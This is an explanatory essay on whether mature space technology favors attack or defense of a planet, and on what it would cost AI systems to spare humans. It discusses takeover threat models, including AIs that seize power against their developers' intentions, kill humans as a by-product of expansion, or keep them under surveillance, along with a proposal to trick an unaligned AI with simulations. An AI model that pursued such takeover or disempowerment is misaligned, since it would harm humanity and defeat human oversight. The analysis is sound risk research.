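# Whether Mature Technology Favors Attack or Defense of a Planet, and What Protecting Humans Would Cost

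## What does it mean for mature technology to favor attack or defense?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from security studies, compares the resources a defender needs to hold a target with those an attacker needs to destroy or take it. Scholars developed the concept for armies and borders. Writers on the long-term future have since applied it to civilizations whose technology is close to the limits of physics, asking whether such a civilization could keep a fixed place like Earth safe from an equally advanced attacker.

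Much of the interest in this question comes from a debate about artificial intelligence. Suppose that many AI systems, more capable than people, come to control most of the resources within reach, and that some of them care about humans a little. A common argument holds that even this would be enough to provide for humanity, because food, light and room for humans would take a negligible share of what such systems own (the sustaining cost). The argument leaves out the other systems, which may care nothing for humans or may gain something by harming them. If one of those can reach Earth with a weapon, stopping it takes a further share of resources (the protection cost). Whether that share is nearly as small as the first depends largely on the offense-defense balance at a level of technology nobody has seen.

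### Technological maturity and the Kardashev scale

A civilization reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly every capability that physics allows and that is worth having. This is an idealization, and no one can list all those capabilities, but it lets us set aside new inventions, which kept shifting the balance between attack and defense in past wars. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, traces these shifts from the medieval castle, which favored the defender, to the cannon that broke it, then to the trenches of the First World War and the tanks and aircraft that got armies moving again. He adds that hardware never shifted the balance alone, since cannon changed little until there were states that could organize and pay for them. Two mature opponents already have every weapon and defense worth having, so the outcome depends on where each side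 is, what resources it has and what it wants.

The usual measure of how much a civilization can spend is energy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the power they use. His Type I stood at roughly humanity's level at the time, 4 × 10¹² watts, while Type II commands the output of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. Later writers came to read Type I as a planet's whole energy budget. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses a smoothed version in which a civilization's index is

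K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts, so that Types I, II and III fall at 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts. World energy supply in 2025 averaged 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which puts humanity at 0.73. Other definitions of energy use give anything from 0.55 to 0.76, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review that also projects Type I for around the year 2500 if growth since 1975 continues. Kardashev himself assumed growth of one percent a year and got Type II in about 3,200 years. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) disputes that growth of this kind goes on for so long. The problem of defending Earth does not turn on the date, only on some attacker eventually commanding far more power than humanity does today.

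Power and maturity are different things. *Kardashev's Conundrum* also objects that the Kardashev scale ranks a wasteful civilization the same as an efficient one, and a mature civilization could well choose to stay small. For weapons, though, power is a fair guide to capability, because throwing a rock or heating a planet takes a minimum amount of energy, however advanced the technology.

The table lists a few quantities for scale. The last row is the asteroid strike in what is now Mexico that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Estimates of its energy vary by at least a factor of ten.

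| Yardstick | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | K = 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | about 9,000 times human energy use |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | about 2.2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| The Chicxulub impact | roughly 3 × 10²³ J | about 500 years of human energy use |

A watt is one joule per second, so the rows can be converted into each other. The Sun radiates as much energy as the Chicxulub impact released in about a thousandth of a second. Earth receives that much sunlight every three weeks without harm because the energy arrives slowly and is spread over half the globe at once. An attacker with a Dyson swarm (a very large number of collectors orbiting a star) that caught only a millionth of the Sun's light would gather the same amount in about 13 minutes. A civilization anywhere near Type II would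 therefore have plenty of energy on the scale of a mass extinction, but it might be hard to deliver that energy in concentrated form past someone trying to prevent it.

### Putting a number on the balance

Critics of offense-defense theory long complained that the balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) responded by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favors the defender. Twenty years earlier, the political scientist Robert Jervis had framed the comparison from the defender's side, asking whether a state can offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces by spending less than a dollar itself.

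The cost-exchange ratio, as in Jervis, is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's spending that it offsets. Defense has the advantage when the ratio is below 1, and offense when it is above 1. Glaser and Kaufmann use the inverse ratio.

In an invented example, an attacker builds a missile for 100 units of money. The defender's interceptors cost 20 each, and it takes three to be reasonably sure of a hit, so stopping the missile costs 60. The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is 0.6, which favors defense. The attacker then adds nine decoys at 1 unit each, raising the cost of the attack to 109. Because the defender cannot tell the decoys from the missile, it must shoot at all ten objects, which costs 600 and raises the ratio to 5.5. Neither side's main weapon has changed, and the advantage shifts only because the defender cannot identify the real threat, which is why so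 much of the argument about planetary defense concerns sensors and warning time.

A ratio alone does not give the price of protection. For that one also needs the size of the threat:

protection cost, as a share of the defender's resources ≈ cost-exchange ratio × (attacker's spending ÷ defender's resources).

With the bad ratio of 5.5, an attacker who spends a thousandth of what the defender owns forces the defender to give up about half a percent of it. With the good ratio of 0.6, an attacker who spends half of what the defender owns forces it to give up 30 percent. So a defender can have the advantage and still need to spend a large share of what it owns. Claiming that a small share is enough requires an assumption about how much the hostile parties own. The formula also treats the ratio as constant, which it may not be. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*,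 modeled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases they found that growing investment on the two sides helps the attacker at first and the defender past some level. The intuition is that enough troops can close the gaps in a line, and a program has only so many flaws to find and patch. If planets behaved the same way, mature technology would favor defense, because investment would be very high. It isn't obvious that they do, because a border can fill up with soldiers, but there is no comparable limit on how hard an attacker can throw something at a planet until its energy runs out.

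### Conquering, destroying and killing

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is about taking territory, and whether it favors attack or defense depends on that goal. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply their framework to Taiwan and include the attacker's territorial goals among four indicators, along with cost. They argue that drones can help the island by wearing down an invading force and complicating its supply, provided Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep producing them. Drones offer these advantages because an invader has to cross the water, land, and stay. They would help much less against an attacker who only wanted to destroy the island from a distance.

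Conquest, destruction and killing therefore each have their own balance between attack and defense. A conqueror must bring enough force to take control and must leave the planet usable, while a destroyer only has to deliver energy. Killing the inhabitants often takes far less energy than destroying the planet. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or a week of the Sun's output. The Chicxulub impact wiped out around three quarters of all species with roughly a billionth of that. Radiation can kill people with even less, since a dose of four or five joules per kilogram kills about half of those who receive it without treatment. That is about 300 joules for an adult, and for eight billion people it totals less than a twentieth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. No weapon could distribute the energy that evenly, but the total is so small that energy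 hardly limits an attacker who wants to kill people rather than destroy the planet.

The claim that whoever first settles a star could hold it against latecomers using few resources is a claim about conquest. It can be true even if the people living on a planet around that star remain easy to kill.

Hammes distinguishes real offensive dominance from the temporary advantage of striking first, and observes that attacks have often run out of strength before reaching their strategic goal. In an ordinary war, a defender who loses ground early may recover it later. Because extinction is permanent, an attacker trying to kill everyone needs only the temporary advantage.

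Human conquerors rarely had such an aim on the scale of a planet. They wanted land, harvests, ports or people to tax, and they breathed the same air as their victims, so whole classes of weapon were useless to them or suicidal. An attacker made of machines, with its factories elsewhere in the solar system, could darken the sky, boil the seas or release a disease without harming anything it depends on. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a forum essay, argues that defenders confined to Earth could not stop a hostile AI that escaped into space and built a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steered a large enough meteorite at the planet. The essay offers no calculation for this, and its conclusion does not cover a friendly civilization with its own presence in space.

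Such an attacker still needs a motive, because having no use for life on Earth is not a reason to spend resources destroying it. The attacker might want the planet's material or the sunlight that falls on it. It might also want humans as hostages, having noticed that another powerful party cares about them.

### What is particular about Earth

Earth is hard to defend even compared with other planets, because nearly everyone lives on it and an attacker needs to succeed only once. It also cannot dodge. Astronomers can compute its position centuries ahead to within much less than its own diameter, so an attacker can aim at where it will be long before it gets there. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* contrasts stars, whose positions are predictable enough to hit with a beam of light even after it has travelled for millions of years, with habitats that deliberately move around and could be anywhere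 in a huge volume by the time the beam arrives. Earth's position is predictable too, so it loses much of the protection that distance might give other targets.

The part of Earth that needs protecting is also very small. The planet's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, but roughly three quarters of its air lies within about 11 kilometers of the surface. Crops, rain and nearly all human life are in or just beneath that layer. The rock below could survive an attack that killed everything on the surface. Human bodies are also fragile. A change of a few degrees in core body temperature will kill a person, as will a few minutes without oxygen, and no planetary shield changes that. People might be safer living deep underground or spread among many habitats, but the defense would then no longer be protecting Earth as people now live on it.

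An attacker can choose among these methods, so the defender has to prepare for all of them. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) make a similar point about hostile and defensive AI systems in the nearer future. They argue that if victory in any one domain is enough for a takeover, good defenses in all the others won't prevent it. They judge the overall balance uncertain, and they reason from scenarios rather than measurements. Suppose there are five ways to attack a planet, each with a cost-exchange ratio of 0.5. An attacker with 100 units to spend can put them all into one method. A defender who must be ready for any of the five has to spend 50 on each, or 250 in total. That makes the real ratio 2.5, even though defense is cheaper than attack for each method taken alone. The total falls if one defense works against several weapons, as a good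 network of telescopes might, or if the defender can see what the attacker is building early enough to prepare for that alone.

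## What would it cost to keep humans alive if nobody attacked them?

Researchers have argued for years about how much it would cost to keep humans alive if nobody attacked them, mostly in online essays and their comment sections. Their estimates are rough but all very low.

### Light and food

An AI that surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm but left a gap for Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, plus whatever it took to maintain the gap and keep the planet from overheating. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept this figure. They discuss it in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fraction is right, but the percentage printed beside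 it, 0.0000045%, is a hundred times too high. They also estimate that a human body needs around 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people.

Eight hundred gigawatts is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. But keeping people alive would take more than that, because they live on food, and crops store only about one percent of the light that falls on them. Growing the food would take about 10 kilowatts of light per person, or 80 terawatts in all, about four times humanity's current energy use. That is still only one part in five trillion of the Sun's output and about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight Earth receives, most of which warms ocean, rock and air. An AI that wanted to save energy could therefore feed everyone with far less sunlight than it would give up by leaving the planet as it is.

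These fractions hold only while the population stays near its present size. If it grew by one percent a year, human bodies at 100 watts each would need the Sun's entire output after about 3,400 years. Population growth on an intact Earth would reach the planet's limits long before then, but in space habitats someone would have to set a limit.

### The price of waiting

An AI that can enclose one star can go on to others, and the sunlight falling on one planet is a tiny fraction of the energy available in billions of galaxies. The AI would lose more from any delay to its expansion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers what would happen after AI systems that work against their developers' intentions seized power. If they had no reason to keep humans alive, he expects their industrial growth would kill everyone as a by-product,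 perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and material. Sparing people would mean limiting that growth on Earth somewhat. He guesses that this would slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month (very likely by less than a year) and use up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

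Greenblatt does not derive the billionth from the month, but a rough derivation is short. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so there is a distance, about 16.5 billion light-years, beyond which nothing that leaves here today can ever arrive. Cosmologists correct for the expansion by measuring distances as they stand now. On that measure, a ship traveling near the speed of light that leaves a year later ends up about one light-year short of where it could have gone. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the proportion of volume lost is three times the proportion of radius lost:

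share of reachable resources lost ≈ 3 × delay ÷ 16.5 billion years.

A year's delay loses the AI one part in 5.5 billion of the resources it could reach, and a month's delay loses one part in 66 billion. Slower ships can't reach as far, but delay shortens their reach in the same proportion, so the share lost barely changes. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, which adds less than a tenth to the loss. Greenblatt's figure of a billionth therefore appears more than large enough to cover a delay of up to a year.

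The same loss is large in absolute terms. If ten billion galaxies lie within reach, each with a hundred billion stars, a year's delay puts about two galaxies out of reach, and a month's delay about 15 billion stars.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar range two years earlier, in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion more resources by killing humans. By the formula above, that range corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years. Christiano thought the true delay was closer to a month than a year. He added that it should be hours or days on the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to advance much faster than he does. Their views therefore imply that an AI would give up the fewest resources by sparing humans, even though they are the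 most convinced that it would kill everyone.

Soares's essay mentions a more direct gain, the energy stored in living things. From memory, he puts the yield from burning a square meter of biosphere at about ten times the energy that a square meter receives from sunlight in a day. Even if that held for all the land on Earth, the total would equal the Sun's output over less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares's point is that the fuel could help an AI still confined to Earth get started a little sooner, but Christiano calls it a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping the planet livable.

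All of this assumes a patient AI. If an AI valued next year's resources one percent less than this year's, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about a twelfth of a percent, some fifty million times more than the loss of reachable space from the same delay. Greenblatt lists impatience among his exceptions, but notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a slow struggle for power and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

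### Earth, shelters or uploads

What an AI would have to give up depends on what counts as keeping humans alive. An AI with only a slight interest in people might boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter, or it might scan their brains and run their minds as software (uploading). Greenblatt ranks these options by how demanding they are. He guesses that keeping people physically alive would cause less than a month's delay, and he expects preserving Earth to require more than that. The formula above gives the table's delays for Earth and for uploads.

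| What the AI keeps | Share of eventual resources | Equivalent delay | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth with its oceans and wildlife | Under a billionth | Under 5.5 years | Nearly everything beyond Earth, and control of the future |
| Human bodies in shelters | Well under a billionth | Probably under a month, very likely under a year | The above, plus their homes and the natural world |
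| Uploads only | About a trillionth, perhaps less | About two days | The above, plus their bodies |

Uploading people would take few resources because the AI would have to hold back only until it had scanned everyone. It could then store the scans and run them at any time. Whether this keeps anyone alive is disputed, since many people doubt that a copy of their mind would be them. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person consents or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise. On that view, keeping alive someone who would refuse takes the resources needed for a shelter or an intact planet, rather than the trillionth needed for an upload.

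### A cheap thing still needs a buyer

Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute any of these costs. They object to the inference that humans will be kept alive because doing so would cost almost nothing. People don't keep piles of forty-one stones in their houses, even though that would also cost almost nothing.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight just because Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, for the same share of his fortune of about $170 billion. That share is $77.18, and Arnault will not send it to you just because he is rich. Humanity also could not count on buying the sunlight. Economists since Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing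 everything, but Yudkowsky answers that this does not guarantee the weaker party enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, an AI could probably get more out of Earth's sunlight than humans could offer for it.

Readers objected to the Arnault example. He has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. Another reader pointed out that he turns strangers away partly because there are so many of them. Sending $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than three times his fortune, whereas the AI has only one Earth to spare. A third noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is an easier request to grant than a gift. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's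 narrower claim. He replied that Arnault could obviously spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he would spend it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to spare humans would let them die. But he argues that a very small motive may be enough, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources, and that small motives are likely. The AI might have picked up some regard for people in training, or others who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later, might offer it something in exchange for keeping them alive. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85 percent and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at around 20 percent, so the chance that the AI has a sufficient motive is about 70 percent. The motive could fail through neglect, for example, since human organizations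 almost never get around to priorities that small, or because of competition between AIs. Counting people killed in the takeover itself, he guesses that half of everyone alive would die and that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent.

Christiano argues for expecting such motives by comparing AIs with people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment, honoring gods or helping strangers. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be messy too, and he sees no good reason to be confident that they would include nothing similar. Soares replied that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference with an improved imitation, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to suit their own taste.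 In his essay he had already said that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is getting an AI to want what its makers intend.

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent probability that an AI would care at least a little about humans. One reader who found the structure of Greenblatt's argument reasonable gave no more than 10 to 15 percent. Better astronomy would not narrow this gap, because the disagreement is about the preferences of an AI that has taken over the world, which nobody has measured.

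### Does a small motive buy a small share?

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a further difficulty. A billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares only slightly about Earth may prefer the galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one percent of it on apples, unless they like variety or get tired of peaches.

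The reader who gave the 10 to 15 percent estimate imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every human it kills and gains a thousand units for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars. The reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to spare humanity. But with the galaxy counts assumed earlier, a month's delay would lose it 15 billion stars, nearly 2,000 times as many, so it would wait only about 23 minutes.

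Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to set aside a billionth or a trillionth of what it owns even after learning how rich it is. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not behave this way. He says people often do, and that even fairly strict utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter found it absurd to expect a highly advanced mind to be so insensitive to scale, but Greenblatt thinks the question is open.

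The same distinction determines how much weight to give another commenter's estimate, offered as an argument against keeping people in their bodies. If a person needs a hundred times their own weight in supporting material, that comes to about eight tonnes. The best computer physics may allow could, with that much material, perform roughly 10³⁹ operations a second, so it would do in one second what all existing computers would do in three billion years. For eight billion people, though, the material adds up to only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass, and the AI could turn the rest into equally good computers. The number of operations lost therefore makes no difference to an AI that budgets in shares, although the small share gives an AI that compares totals no reason to spare anyone.

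A large enough reward from outside could save humans from the second sort of AI. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that any future civilization that builds AI safely should run many convincing simulations of AI takeovers and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that leaves its humans alone. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would weigh losing one planet against possibly gaining ten, so it should cooperate if it saw more than one chance in eleven that it was being tested. The rewards also reflect the ranking of uploads below living bodies, since an AI would get ten planets for leaving humans in peace on Earth but only two for uploading them.

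However, Matolcsi assumes the AI would give up only one planet by sparing humans, which leaves out the delay. An AI that expected to lose billions of stars by waiting a month would want far more than ten planets. A civilization with galaxies could offer more and still use only a tiny share of its wealth, though it would have to give the reward in every simulation where the AI passed. The scheme also works only if such a civilization exists and wants to make the offer. Soares doubts both, and he thinks the AI would have no particular reason to expect simulators who reward kindness.

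### Keeping humans from becoming a threat

Living humans might also be a security risk to an AI. A species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would take few resources compared with the energy human bodies use, let alone compared with a trillionth of all resources. The AIs would need such guards and machines everywhere else anyway, so they would only have to make more copies.

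Shulman gives no figures, but ten guards per person, each drawing as much power as a human body, would need 8 terawatts, less than half of what humanity uses today. Christiano estimates in the same discussion that even a moderately advanced civilization could cut the risk of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, also expects the necessary infrastructure to take only a fraction of the resources the AIs had allotted to humanity, provided that the AIs are far enough ahead and do not regard human extinction as an easy choice.

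Soares may well be right that killing humans is easier than protecting them, but the difference in resources is far too small to matter to an AI that wants humans alive, and an AI that doesn't want them alive would not use even that much to protect them. The estimates are less certain over long periods, because the guards would have to succeed for as long as humans existed, perhaps billions of years, and nobody in the discussion estimates how often they would fail.

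None of these figures includes guarding humans against a third party. The gap in the Dyson swarm and the month of delay are what AIs would give up to avoid killing people, the 800 gigawatts is the energy human bodies need, and Shulman's police would watch humans on behalf of the AIs. Matolcsi does ask his AI to head off other dangers to humanity, above all other dangerous AIs, but he doesn't estimate what that would take. Greenblatt's main estimate leaves little room for an outside attacker because he defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of civilizations that began on Earth. If those AIs act together, the only attackers left would be aliens.

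## Why might distance favor the defender, and why is a planet an exception?

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives the most detailed argument that a mature civilization could fend off an equal using few resources. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented the argument to a wider audience in June 2026. Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, each controlled by a single Type III civilization. The two civilizations have similar resources and nothing left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light or open a wormhole. He concludes that the attacker would use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain by winning. Almost all his reasons depend on the defender not living on planets.

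### What distance does to each weapon

The first weapon he considers is a beam. An attacker might combine lasers on Dyson swarms all over its galaxy to put about 10³⁵ watts on one target. The beam would travel at the speed of light, so the victim would get no warning. It would deliver enough energy to blow Earth apart in about 2.5 milliseconds (Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is roughly a thousand times too short).

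Because light spreads as it travels, hitting a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius at that range would take a mirror, or a synchronized array of lasers, about 100 million kilometers across. Millidge's estimate, mirrors thousands of kilometers across, is far too small. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of his essay, points out the error but gives a figure at least a thousand times too large. A Dyson swarm is already about the right size, so the weapon remains possible in principle if its owner can keep all the lasers synchronized.

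The attacker's main difficulty is that its information is old. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its velocity by 100 meters per second just after the moment the attacker sees, then by the time the beam arrived, the habitat could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of where the attacker expected it. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts over that area, the habitat would receive about a tenth as much light as Earth gets from the Sun, and the defender would have billions of other habitats.

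A relativistic projectile can hit a moving target because it carries its own sensors and thrusters. Millidge's attacker launches it toward a broad region of the galaxy, and it picks a target during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of flight. But at 90 percent of light speed, it would reach the Milky Way about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. A defender who spotted it could use lasers to blind its sensors and boil material off one side, which would push it off course. Space is so empty that the projectile would then probably hit nothing, so the defender would not have to destroy it. The unsigned critique objects that deflection would take a lot of energy, around 10²⁰ joules for a billion-kilogram projectile. That is still only about a millionth of the energy such a projectile carries.

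Invasion ships have the hardest time, because they have to stop. A ship that brakes with rockets must carry the fuel across the whole distance, and the amount grows very quickly with speed. If the ship travels at speed v and its exhaust leaves at speed u, then

mass before braking ÷ mass after braking = [(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)]^(c/2u),

where c is the speed of light. With exhaust at a tenth of light speed, stopping from half of light speed takes 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne delivered. Stopping from 90 percent takes about 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust also points at the people the invader hopes to surprise, for what could be thousands of years. A magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between galaxies would save the fuel, as the critique points out, but the drag gives off radiation that would also betray the ship.

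Invaders who survived all this would face an opponent with its industry intact, while their own reinforcements were millions of years away. Millidge's attacker therefore sends them last. It first maps the defender's galaxy for millions of years, then times beams and projectiles to arrive together. It keeps firing without knowing what the first strike achieved, because that news takes 2.5 million years to arrive. Once the defenses have worn down, small self-replicating machines enter the galaxy, multiply in the wreckage and build lasers of their own. Getting close in this way is the attacker's best hope, because the machines can aim with information that is hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

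### How the defender would have to live

Millidge's defender lives in billions of mobile habitats instead of fixed places. It extracts hydrogen from its stars (starlifting) and gives each habitat enough fusion fuel for billions of years. The habitats change their orbits at random every few thousand years. Wiblin quotes Millidge as saying that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender may keep some equipment near stars or around the black hole at the galaxy's center, but it treats that equipment as expendable.

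The fog still needs active defenses. Telescopes and radar stations, with many spares, watch for unusual objects far outside the galaxy, and clouds of dust along the likely approaches damage projectiles and light them up. Laser stations cover overlapping areas so that losing a few leaves no gap. The defender also stores copies of its minds in many places and keeps spare factories, switched off and cold, on obscure orbits where an enemy is unlikely to find them. Some of its forces survive to strike back, and others hunt down any self-replicating machine that gets through.

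Scattered habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, and the unsigned critique's objection is that spreading out therefore hides nothing. But Millidge's argument does not depend on hiding the working habitats. They would look from outside like an even glow, and the attacker would still have to guess where each heat source had gone in the last five million years.

Living this way uses resources less efficiently and slows down thinking. Starlifting and fusion are less efficient than collecting sunlight with a Dyson swarm, and every random change of orbit uses fuel. Light crosses a computer the size of Earth in about a twenty-fourth of a second, but takes over eight minutes to cross one as wide as the distance between Earth and the Sun. A civilization that wants its largest minds to think fast therefore has to keep them compact, which makes them targets. Because a beam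 gives no warning, the civilization can't wait for a war to spread them out, so it has to accept these disadvantages in peacetime too.

Millidge estimates neither this price nor the cost-exchange ratio. He expects a prepared defender to need only a relatively small fraction of its resources, and thinks a stubborn attacker could keep up a siege indefinitely with a small but real fraction of its own. These are judgments about which side of 1 the ratio falls on. They don't establish whether the defender's share would be a tenth or a billionth, and the argument that keeping humans would take few resources works only if the share is close to a billionth.

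### Why Earth gets so little from distance

Millidge advises humanity to move some people off planets as soon as possible, because a distant power could launch a surprise strike on almost anything that follows a predictable path. Wiblin thinks humanity will remain most vulnerable while it clusters around a few predictable objects, including Mars and a Dyson swarm around the Sun.

Earth's position along its orbit can be predicted for only about 100 million years, not the billions Wiblin claims, because small disturbances among the planets build up. But a shot from Andromeda needs a forecast of only five million years. Millidge lists "perhaps planets" among the mobile targets that would be hard to hit, and a mature defender could spoil the forecast by changing Earth's speed by a few millimeters per second, which over five million years could put it anywhere on its orbit. Earth would still have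 to stay on or near that orbit to remain habitable, however, and an attacker with 10³⁵ watts could light up the entire disc inside it at a billion times the strength of sunlight. The habitat in the earlier example escapes because it can be light-years from where the attacker expects it, and Earth can't go that far without freezing.

A planet is also an easier target. A projectile aimed at a habitat has to search for its target and correct its course, and the defender can detect it when it does either. If the target is a planet, the projectile can make its corrections early and then coast, cold and silent. Blinding it would then achieve nothing, so the defender would have to push it off course. A projectile headed for the center of Earth must shift by more than 6,400 kilometers to miss, while a small habitat might be safe if the projectile passed a hundred meters away.

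Armor is the remaining option for something that can't move. Millidge thinks a shield could in theory withstand a long strike from a galaxy's combined lasers, but that it might need the mass of several stars and a cooling system many times wider than Earth's orbit. The Sun alone has 333,000 times Earth's mass. This is the worst case, and a weaker attacker would require a smaller shield, but it explains why he thinks moving takes fewer resources than any other defense. He also suggests sheltering vital equipment behind a black hole, but Earth has none nearby. According to the unsigned critique, black holes also bend passing light inward and can focus it on whatever lies behind them.

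Wiblin argues that a distant galaxy is little cause for worry over the next thousand years, since nobody has destroyed Earth in the last billion. Signs of life have been visible from afar for hundreds of millions of years, so he and Millidge both take Earth's survival as evidence that no hostile Type III civilization is nearby. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because observers can only find themselves on planets that escaped destruction, and so would see a clean history even in a dangerous universe. The futurist Anders Sandberg described this bias in a 2023 interview with Wiblin. He was talking about asteroids, but the same bias applies to alien lasers. Observing other galaxies would give better evidence, because a war or a vast civilization there ought to be visible and our own survival does not bias what we see.

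### The balance at different scales

Sandberg, then at Oxford and writing a long book on what physics would allow civilizations to do, gave a more mixed account of war in space in the interview. He agrees that distance protects those who can move, but he does not think safety simply increases with distance. For the book, he had calculated that lasers covering a Dyson swarm could boil planets many light-years away, while people on a freely moving spacecraft would be safe because the attacker could see only where they had been years before.

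In Earth orbit, he says, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. War is harder between planets, because a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive and the target can move away. The trend may reverse once civilizations can easily cross interstellar distances, because each star system is then within reach of its neighbors, and he thinks it would be hard for several warring parties to share a system. At the scale of a galaxy, a conflict might again take too long to organize, though he calls this very unclear. On the largest scale he expects peace, because the expansion of the universe carries regions so far apart that no signal can pass between them.

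Much of this pattern arises because the attacker aims using old information. The table shows how old that information is when a beam arrives, and how far a habitat could have drifted by then after changing its velocity by 100 meters per second.

| Where the attacker is | Age of its information | Habitat's possible drift | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far away as the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 260 meters | Attacker, in Sandberg's view of Earth orbit |
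| As far away as Jupiter is from the Sun | 87 minutes | 500 kilometers | Defender at first, according to Sandberg |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 27 million kilometers | Unclear to Sandberg; defender by a little, according to Millidge |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 1.7 light-years | Defender by a lot, according to Millidge |
| Beyond the reach of any signal | No contact | No limit | Nobody can attack |

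Even for Earth orbit, the top row, specialists dispute which side has the advantage, although people have been putting hardware there for decades. The US Army officer Bradley Townsend (2018), in *Space*, points out that armed forces buy equipment to suit the balance between offense and defense they believe in, and learn the true one only when war starts. In *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, he argues that the common view that Earth orbit favors offense is mistaken and pushes states into an arms race that makes them less safe. He recommends strong defenses as a hedge. This disagreement over existing satellites is a reason to put little confidence in any verdict on wars between stars.

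The row for neighboring stars matters most for plans to divide up the galaxy. William MacAskill writes, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that if star systems strongly favor their defenders, then whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. He presents this as a plausible possibility and does not argue that defenders have such an advantage. Millidge finds the two sides much more evenly matched between neighboring stars than between galaxies, with only a small advantage for a defender who follows the same scattered way of life. MacAskill also estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He is discussing settlement, but a craft that does not slow down would be a weapon, so his estimate suggests that launching an attack on a neighboring star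 would take little energy relative to the Sun's output.

### Equal, prepared and interested in profit

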